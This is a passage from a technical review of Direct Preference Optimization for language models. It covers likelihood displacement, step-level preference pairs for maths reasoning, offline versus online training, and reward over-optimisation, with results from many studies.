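Displacement does no harm when the probability moves to answers at least as good as the chosen one. For example, a request for a birthday message has many good answers, and the chosen one may be mediocre, so a developer has little reason to keep its exact wording likely. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement is often harmless there. Displacement is more dangerous when the model must stay within a narrow set of acceptable answers, as with refusals.

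The amount of training also matters. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO and with their own loss, SquaredPO. SquaredPO divides β by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability. If a response's probability has halved, its β doubles, which limits any further drop.

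After one pass over the data, the likelihood of chosen responses had fallen further under DPO than under SquaredPO, but the two models performed almost equally on general benchmarks, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO. Their results diverged with further passes. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's rate stayed at about 51%. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Repeated passes can damage a model in other ways, so displacement may not explain the whole decline. The researchers also used a β of 0.01, which lets a model move far from the reference model.

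### How DPO widens the margin

Recent measurements suggest that DPO widens the margin mainly by suppressing rejected responses, especially late in training. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the push toward chosen responses from the push against rejected ones in a Pythia-2.8B model trained on UltraFeedback. The push against rejected responses had little influence at first but gradually came to dominate. In the 2026 experiment by Mouiche and Bahi, suppression accounted for the entire margin, since the chosen responses also became less likely.

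Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They collected its wrong solutions to maths problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each one with as few edits as possible, which produced about 4,000 closely matched pairs. Late in DPO training, the implicit reward of the corrected solutions stopped growing while that of the wrong ones fell sharply. Lin and Han argue that a relative ranking is a poor fit for problems with a right answer, and one of the losses they propose scores each response separately:

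−log σ(implicit reward of chosen) − log σ(−implicit reward of rejected)

This loss is 0.97 for the first outcome in the opening example and 1.06 for the second, so it favours the first, in which the chosen response becomes more likely.

Chosen responses became more likely when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of dissimilar responses, so whether training suppresses chosen responses depends on the data as well as the loss.

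A developer can check for the problem during training by watching for negative implicit rewards on the chosen responses. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports 16 DPO runs with different settings on a model that uses software tools to carry out airline, retail and banking tasks. One run improved the scores on all three kinds of task, while another reduced the banking score to 0.01. Across the runs, a positive implicit reward for the chosen responses was more useful than the margin or the share of pairs ranked correctly for deciding which saved version of the model to keep.

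## Step-by-step reasoning from pairs of solutions (2024 onward)

Language models usually solve mathematics problems more accurately when they write out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before the answer. When the answers are known, a program can label the preference pairs by choosing right solutions over wrong ones. At first, training on such pairs with plain DPO improved models little and sometimes made them much worse. Researchers then tried changing the loss and comparing single steps instead of whole solutions.

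### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

In 2024 Pang and colleagues applied DPO in rounds to Llama-2-70B-chat. For their main experiment they used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with about 7,500 for training. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to every problem.
2. A program marks a solution as right if its final answer matches the known one. The dataset's human-written solution joins the right ones, so every problem has at least one.
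3. The program forms 10 pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. It skips problems that have no wrong solutions.
4. Training on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs produces the next model, with the current model as the reference model.

The researchers added the imitation term from the previous section to the DPO loss, dividing it by the number of tokens in the chosen solution. After some tuning, they gave the term a weight of 1 and set β to 0.1. GSM8K is too easy for current models, so the scores themselves don't matter, but the comparisons are still useful.

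| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions from round 1 | 65.2% |
| Plain DPO on the pairs from round 1 | 61.8% |
| DPO with the imitation term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

With the same pairs, adding the imitation term raised the score by 11.3 points. Without it, the model assigned less probability to the chosen solutions as training went on, an example of likelihood displacement. Running SFT on the chosen solutions and then plain DPO did not help, and the score was 60.3%.

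*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason why plain DPO suits this task poorly. A right answer is always preferred to a wrong one, and the Bradley-Terry model gives that preference a probability of 100% only if the gap between their scores is infinite. At the exact optimum, the wrong solution therefore has zero probability, whatever the value of β. Wrong solutions share many tokens with right ones, so pushing their probability toward zero can damage the right ones too.

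Part of the improvement over the four rounds came from the model more reliably giving answers it could already reach. When the researchers sampled 32 solutions and took the most common answer, the original model scored 70.7% and the final one 88.7%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 26 without this voting. The method also raised accuracy on the competition problems of MATH from 12.5% to 20.8%, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 77.8% to 86.7%.

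### Why the gains shrank

The four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of problems limited how much the model could learn.

A problem produces useful pairs only while the model solves it in some attempts and fails in others. If the model solves a problem half the time, 30 samples will almost certainly include both outcomes. If it succeeds 99% of the time, all 30 samples are right in about three rounds out of four (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74), and the problem yields no pairs in those rounds. If the model never solves a problem, the human-written solution is the only available chosen response in every round.

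For rounds 3 and 4, the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to get enough wrong solutions. This kept the number of pairs up, but it may have added mistakes the model would rarely make in normal use.

New solutions from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the original model. Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8% accuracy, while a second round gave 78.0%. No later round added new problems, so the plateau could reflect either the lack of new problems or the limits of the model.

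### A right answer from a wrong step

The program that labels these pairs checks only the final answer. Suppose a model writes two solutions to the problem about the coat that costs $40 after a 20% discount.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A 20% discount takes a quarter off the full price. | The sale price is 80% of the full price. |
| 2 | A quarter of $40 is $10. | The full price is $40 ÷ 0.8. |
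| 3 | The full price was $40 + $10 = $50. | $40 ÷ 0.8 = $48. |
| Label | Chosen | Rejected |

Solution A reaches the right answer because its two mistakes cancel out. It treats a 20% discount as a quarter instead of a fifth, and it applies that fraction to the $40 instead of the full price. Solution B uses the right method but makes an error in the last division.

DPO on this pair raises the probability of the false rule in A and lowers the probability of two correct steps in B. On another problem, such as pricing a $60 coat at 20% off, the false rule gives $45 instead of $48. Over thousands of pairs, sound steps should appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so training still tends to favour them. But training this way cannot correct a bad habit that usually leads to the right answer.

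The label also treats a single slip like B's the same as a hopeless attempt. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, replace right-or-wrong labels with a judge's scores between 0 and 1. A solution with sound reasoning and one arithmetic error gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. Their method raised accuracy by up to 6.6 points on problems like those in training, but it also taught the models to choose between solution strategies, so the finer scores may account for only part of the gain. The judge was a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose scores correlated at 0.85 with whether the answer was right.

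### Finding the first wrong step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares single steps. It starts with solutions that the model wrote in numbered steps and that reached a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first error. The model then writes several continuations from the last correct step, and these supply a correct replacement for the wrong step.

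For solution B, the pair would be:

- Prompt: the problem, followed by steps 1 and 2.
- Chosen: "$40 ÷ 0.8 = $50."
- Rejected: "$40 ÷ 0.8 = $48."

Steps 1 and 2 are now part of the prompt, so the loss no longer lowers their probability. Solution A would never enter this dataset, because its final answer is right and so nobody checks it for errors.

Lai and colleagues used about 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps to raise MATH scores by nearly 3 points for models with more than 70 billion parameters. They found that replacement reasoning steps written by the model itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4.

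Checking every step takes a lot of work, but several methods label steps with less work. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) has the model finish a solution many times from each step and counts how often the answer is wrong. If the error rate rises after a step, the step is labeled unreliable. This estimate is noisy. If half of all continuations fail both before and after a harmless step, eight samples from each point will still show a rise about 40% of the time. The test could also miss the false rule in solution A if the model usually went on to write "$50".

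*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes its pairs from a tree search and needs no known answers. At each point, the model proposes 10 next steps and rates each as likely or impossible to help. The search continues from the five rated highest. When it ends, the steps on the selected path become the chosen responses, and the other steps proposed at the same points become the rejected ones. Some rejected steps may be good, since only the model's own ratings counted against them.

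Zhang and colleagues tested this on question answering, fact checking and arithmetic with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment three times. Average accuracy rose by up to 4.3 points. The trained models matched or beat the tree search, which took more than 50 times as long per answer. Much of the benefit of searching therefore carried over into ordinary step-by-step writing.

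### How much step labels help

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Step-DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For two of the models, they used the versions released by Step-DPO's inventors. They also ran plain DPO and their own method, which weights every step. Each table cell shows accuracy on MATH, then GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
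| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, after SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base, after SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, after SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Step-DPO changed most scores by about a point or less. On two harder problem sets outside the training data, it lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons. The models were much smaller than those for which Lai and colleagues reported their largest gains, so both results can be right.

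The fall from 88.3% to 27.3% looks like a failed training run, which better settings or an imitation term might have prevented. In Lin's experiments with another version of Qwen2-7B, plain DPO raised accuracy from 81.7% to 81.9% on GSM8K and from 54.2% to 54.6% on MATH, while Step-DPO reached 82.1% and 55.1%. Each 0.2-point difference on GSM8K is about three of its 1,319 test problems.

Full-Step-DPO did best in every row, although its step labels come from final answers. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and marked every step of a correct solution as good and every step of an incorrect one as bad. They trained a model to predict these marks from each step and the text before it. Any one mark may be wrong, but a step that appears mostly in correct solutions gets a high score.

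Training gives more weight to low-scoring steps in a rejected solution. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights under the researchers' settings are 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38. Training still pushes down the probability of the correct first step, but less strongly than that of the other two. Solution A remains a problem because the scoring model learns to rate that solution's false rule highly if the rule usually accompanies right answers.

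DPO may also barely improve maths scores when the two solutions are closely matched. In Lin and Han's experiment with minimally corrected solutions, plain DPO raised the average score on six maths tests only from 46.8% to 46.9%. Training on the same pairs with their loss, which scores each response separately, raised it to 51.5%, and a version with a moving threshold raised it to 52.1%. SFT on the corrected solutions raised it to 50.5% but made the model worse at following instructions, whereas DPO did not.

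Step-level pairs have since spread to agents that operate software, where one wrong click can spoil a long task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, recommends comparing two attempts that took different actions after reaching the same web page. If the goal was to set a field to "High", the action that did so becomes the chosen response and the one that set it to "Low" becomes the rejected response. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes similar pairs for computer-use agents and adds another kind that starts from the screen after a mistake, where the chosen response is to stop and reflect and the rejected response is to carry on blindly.

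### Do the right and wrong labels matter?

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much of the improvement depends on which answer is right. They had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 problems and built four sets of pairs from the solutions: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO.

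Before this training, the model averaged about 71.1% on seven maths tests. All four trained models scored higher, including the one trained with deliberately reversed labels. The model trained to prefer right solutions over wrong ones scored highest, at 73.0%, and the one trained on pairs of wrong solutions scored lowest, at 71.9%. On science and technical questions, the two models trained with wrong solutions as the rejected responses scored 57.3% and 57.1%, and the two trained with right solutions as the rejected responses scored 56.7% and 56.6%.

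Lee and colleagues conclude that right answers contribute to learning but do not dominate it, and that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. The differences between the versions they trained are too small to support a firm conclusion. They trained each version once and gave no error bars. If scores from repeated runs of a single recipe had a standard deviation of half a point, four runs would typically span about one point, close to the 1.1 points observed here. Variation of that size is plausible, since two of the seven tests have only 30 problems each.

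All four gains also depend on the same baseline score. If the untrained model scored half a point too low by chance, the smallest gain would shrink from 0.8 points to 0.3. The researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which could also favour the trained models. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Xu and colleagues used, so small changes are unsurprising regardless of how the pairs were labelled.

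Even if the gains are real, better reasoning in the chosen solutions does not easily explain them. In the right-over-right set, the same model wrote both solutions, so neither side had better reasoning on average unless the researchers picked the better solution as the chosen response. In the wrong-over-right set, the rejected solutions probably had the better reasoning. If training on each of these two sets helped, the cause may be something that all four sets share, such as practice on mathematical text from another model. Scoring the reasoning in each set and repeating the runs with randomly assigned labels would help settle this.

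### Choosing pairs by the quality of their steps

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues measured reasoning quality directly. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality: whether it uses the values given in the problem
- strategy coherence: whether the overall plan makes sense
- step coherence: whether each step follows from the one before
- computational precision: whether the arithmetic is right
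- signal-to-noise: whether it avoids repetition and digressions

The researchers had 16,500 pairs in which a solution by a 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, was chosen over one by the much weaker s1-3B. For each quality, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in score.

Training on only 1,000 selected pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on easier maths tests and 2.3 on harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder tests came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Selecting pairs by step coherence worked most consistently, with the best or nearly the best results across subset sizes and subjects.

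Step coherence's lead over strategy coherence means little, because the top 1,000 pairs by each criterion overlapped by 87.1%, so the two training sets differed in only about 130 pairs. The researchers compared their selections with the full set but not with random selections of the same size, so the result may mainly show that DPO needs few pairs of this kind. Still, a developer who can train on only a few thousand pairs has some reason to try step coherence first.

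Lee and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the chosen solutions, keeping s1-3B for the rejected ones. As that model became stronger, the average difference in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Maths scores barely changed, but science and programming scores rose steadily. Pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B, with no check of the answers, improved maths about as much as right-over-wrong pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. A stronger model's solutions differ in many ways besides the five qualities, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

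### Training towards shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, many of them repeating or rechecking earlier work. A simple way to shorten their output is to train on pairs where the chosen response is the shortest correct solution and the rejected response is a longer one, either correct or incorrect. When both solutions are correct, the label favors the shorter one and carries no information about accuracy.

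In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted this recipe from the Kimi 1.5 model and tried it on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition problems, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Token counts include only solutions with correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
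| None | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| Shortest right solution, plain DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| Same pairs, with an imitation term | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |
| ChainPrune | 58.3% | 5,688 | 93.0% | 2,170 |

Plain DPO shortened the reasoning but lost some accuracy, which adding the imitation term restored. On programming problems, which were not in the training data, the plain DPO model's score fell from 31.3% to 17.0% as its solutions shrank by half.

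On AIME, correct solutions from the plain DPO model used fewer tokens but more steps, averaging 306, up from 253, because the model broke its reasoning into many short fragments. To reduce both, ChainPrune merges equivalent steps from 16 sampled solutions and looks for a path to the right answer that is short in tokens and in steps. It then trains with DPO and the imitation term.

Pan and colleagues also had three judge models look for faulty steps in the MATH500 solutions, with people reviewing the disputed cases. The number of faulty steps fell by 58%, from 102 to 43. But the average length of a solution, right or wrong, also fell, from 146 steps to 72. If the counts cover the same 500 problems, faults per step fell by only about 15%, so most of the improvement came from writing less. The model still wrote some faulty steps, even though it got 93% of the answers right.

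### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Even a flawless chain of thought may not be faithful. A model might recall an answer from its training data and then write plausible steps leading to it. An answer check or a judge of step coherence would give that solution the same label as one in which the model used the steps to reach the answer, because the text could be identical.

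The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that preference training on steps produces more faithful reasoning than training on final answers. It cites Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, by Pang and colleagues, as one example and describes it as penalising incorrect intermediate steps. However, the method does not check intermediate steps, and its results are accuracy scores, which do not measure faithfulness.

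A more direct test is to change a step and let the model continue. Suppose someone edits a solution to the coat problem to read "$40 ÷ 0.8 = $60". If the model still concludes that the coat cost $50, without pointing out the error, the written step did not determine the answer. A rise in accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6% does not show whether a model would pass this test.

### Answering when no answer is possible

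Every problem in GSM8K has an answer, so a response that says "I can't tell from this information" counts as wrong and can appear in a pair only as the rejected response. Such pairs do not train a model to recognise requests it cannot fulfil.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models that can call software tools. They wrote queries that require a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in a named village, and then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one version and only an irrelevant tool in the other. A judge model counted how often the tested model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

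The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with and without written reasoning before each call. They then tried two remedies on the version with reasoning. The reward in the last column measures success on tasks where the right tools are available.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
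| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning, not DPO, caused the rise in failures here, mainly in the version with written reasoning. Training only on GSM8K problems with automatically checked answers also increased failures. Models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 failed more often too, as did Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, though in some cases only slightly. Yin and colleagues attribute the effect to reasoning itself. However, the version with written reasoning had also learned the task much better, so it may have failed more partly because training had changed it more.

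Yin and colleagues used DPO with pairs that favored admitting a tool was missing over inventing a tool call. To keep the model from refusing everything, they added pairs that favored a correct call over an evasive refusal. DPO undid about three fifths of the rise in failures and about half of the gain in task reward. They describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but a single DPO run on one model cannot establish that, and a different mix of the two kinds of pair might lose less. The run does show that pairs can teach a model to admit it lacks a tool, if that admission is the chosen response in some of them.

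## Fixed pairs compared with fresh samples (2024 onward)

DPO could teach a model to admit that it lacked a tool because the training pairs included such admissions. A fixed dataset contains no judgements of responses outside it, but training still changes their probabilities, because the same network produces all responses and the probabilities must add up to 1. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how well a dataset represents the responses a model might write.

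In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO works on material unlike its training data, compared with learning from a separate reward model, and whether it over-optimises as RLHF does. Answering these questions meant comparing offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with online training, in which the model writes new responses as it learns and a program or another model scores them.

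### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain one pair, with A chosen over B. Here are two policies DPO could reach with β = 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| First outcome | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Second outcome | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1.80 |

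Both outcomes make A nine times as probable as B, so they have the same margin and the same loss, 0.589. But in the second the model nearly always writes C, which might be excellent or might be gibberish. RLHF would treat the two outcomes differently. The second policy would write C in nine samples out of ten, the reward model would score it each time, and the KL penalty would be more than five times as large. (If the reward model overrated C, RLHF could end up there too.)

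In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme version of the example, in which the reference model never writes C. DPO can still give C a probability of 0.9, whereas RLHF's KL penalty for doing so would be infinite. They prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies minimise it too. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty, applied to its own samples, limited their effect.

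Training can also improve a model by making an untested response more likely. In an example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a question has a brief, a medium and a detailed answer, and the model starts by giving each a probability of one third. The brief answer's score is a brevity weight, the detailed answer's score is a detail weight, and the medium answer's score is half of each. In the only training pair, the medium answer is chosen over the brief one. Training can fit this pair by moving one point from the brevity weight to the detail weight, which changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The chosen answer has become less likely, and only the untested detailed answer has become more likely. If readers like detail, the model now favours an answer better than any in its data. If they don't, the model has failed in the same way as in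 the jump from six bold sections to 81.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues worked out what coverage each method needs to guarantee that it gets close to the best policy, assuming that the pairs come from the reference model. DPO needs "global coverage", which means that, for some constant K, no policy makes any response more than K times as probable as the reference model does. Since a policy could put all its probability on a single response, every possible response needs a reference probability of at least 1/K. If this holds, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to K times its root-mean-square error in predicting rewards. If it fails, a DPO policy can predict the rewards of the reference model's responses almost perfectly and still do infinitely badly on the RLHF objective.

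Online RLHF needs such a limit only for policies near the reference model, because the trained policy's KL divergence from that model can't exceed its gain in reward divided by β. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the divergence is at most 20.

Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so the infinite failure can't happen in practice. But with 10^500 possible responses, K would have to be at least 10^500, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The constant for nearby policies can also be large. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect online training to be safer, but it doesn't measure how much safer.

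Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, runs DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. So some of the benefit of fresh samples comes from keeping the model near its starting point. Song and colleagues note that PPO still had a higher win rate on the summaries, so this doesn't explain all of the benefit.

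### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. For the safety experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then trained it on the SafeRLHF pairs, whose responses came from other models. Separate evaluation models measured how often its responses were safe and scored their helpfulness on a scale where an existing model's score was zero.

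| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

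In iterative DPO, the current model wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them. This solved the safety problem but left helpfulness slightly below its starting level. Two changes that required no online sampling also helped a great deal: first familiarizing the model with the kind of text in the pairs, and then dropping the least informative pairs. A good part of DPO's initial failure therefore came from a mismatch between the model and the data.

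GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to DPO's 42% of the time on Anthropic's dialogues and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. PPO's lead was smaller against iterative DPO, whose replies GPT-4 preferred 28% of the time, compared with 36% for PPO's.

The widest gaps were in competitive programming, where the labels came from test cases. On CodeContests, where each model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. The DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, so its training run seems to have failed, and the zero is probably not a fair measure of the method.

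PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems of another benchmark, APPS, the first PPO version scored 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Larger batches and two other refinements raised PPO's score to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even the refined PPO did no better than SFT. The experiments are good evidence that carefully tuned PPO beats an ordinary DPO run, but weaker evidence of how much the two would differ if both were tuned equally carefully. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found differences of only a few per cent.

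### What online training adds

PPO and DPO differ in many ways besides the source of their responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the source by using the IPO loss, which sets a fixed target for the margin, in both online and offline training. The offline runs used a fixed set of pairs. The online runs used pairs of fresh samples, labelled by a preference model trained on that same fixed set, so online training added no information about human preferences.

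A model with 11 billion parameters, instead of people, labelled the original pairs and later judged the trained policies, most of which had 770 million parameters. On all four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate than the offline ones, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence. Both kinds of policy got worse after moving too far from the SFT model.

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

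| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online data are more varied | Offline training on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little gain, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| The offline policy is worse at telling which response is better | Comparison of that accuracy with win rates | Almost no relation |
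| A loss that compares two responses is to blame | SFT on the better response of each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and light shuffling did no harm. Thorough shuffling removed most of the online run's advantage, even though the responses were the same. A pair seems to help most when its responses are what the model would write at that point in training. This is consistent with the results for fixed datasets, where the better ones had at least one response per pair from the SFT model.

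This qualifies the coverage explanation but does not contradict the theorem, because Song and colleagues' argument depends on applying the penalty to the current policy's own samples, and the shuffled pairs come from other policies. Tang and colleagues worked with small models and did not test DPO itself, though they expected a similar pattern.

In the third row, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly by the end of training. The online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses, so a developer who chose a model by ranking accuracy would have kept the one that wrote worse responses.

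### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

DPO's implicit reward can score any response, so researchers can compare it with a reward model trained on the same pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes or Anthropic's dialogues, starting from three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each ranked pairs correctly.

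The implicit reward and the separate reward model performed about equally well on held-out pairs from the training source, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other sources, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward was also weaker when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the responses changed.

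A possible reason is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. To rank two responses correctly, the policy has to assign sensible probabilities to every token in both, whereas a reward model only has to produce one number for each response. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

Even at three per cent, the errors can add up when the scores are used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with two rounds of iterative DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. It rose to 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the new pairs and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

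The implicit reward can still be useful. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to label a model's own responses for further rounds of DPO, without outside feedback. They report gains of more than 8% in length-controlled win rate for every model they tried. However, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) supports Lin and colleagues' side of the comparison. It finds that iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO even when both start from the same data, and attributes part of the gap to the separate preference model that only the iterative version keeps. It proposes training an offline policy to match that model's probabilities.

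### Training past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the over-optimisation of separate reward models by using one large reward model in place of human labellers. DPO has no separate score to exploit, so it was not obvious that over-optimisation would also occur there.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. When β was small, the best model often came a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data.

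A formula that earlier work had fitted to RLHF described these curves too:

gain in quality ≈ d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. If a is 2 and b is 1, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and falls to zero by about 55. The formula can describe a set of finished runs, but a developer needs some of those runs to estimate a and b.

The problem was smaller in larger models and in models trained with IPO. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not remove it. Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so the only reliable way to find the peak was to have a judge compare summaries from several saved versions of the model.

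Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many policies fit the same pairs equally well, and some of these favour responses outside the data. Contradictory labels worsen the problem. If one labeller picks A over B and another picks B over A, the loss is lowest when A and B stay equally likely, even if a third response, C, takes nearly all the probability.

### Why many teams keep the data fixed

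Generating text throughout online training takes even more resources for agents, because each attempt may involve dozens of searches and web pages. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers chose DPO for this reason. They had the SFT model make several attempts at each task, scored the attempts, and built about 21,000 pairs in which the chosen attempt scored higher than the rejected one. The dataset is fixed, but the attempts come from the model about to be trained, and Tang and colleagues found this kind of fixed dataset the most useful.

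Fixed pairs are also reusable. A team can try ten values of β on the same 21,000 pairs without running the agent again, and can check the data for errors before training. In an online run the data depend on the policy, so changing a setting also changes the data, and a mistake in the reward shows up only after the model has begun to exploit it. Online training can also fail without any fault in the reward, as in PPO's fall from 38.6% to 18.0% on APPS.

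### New pairs from the current model

Online DPO keeps the loss and replaces the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out as a loop:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs.
5. The loop starts again with the updated policy.

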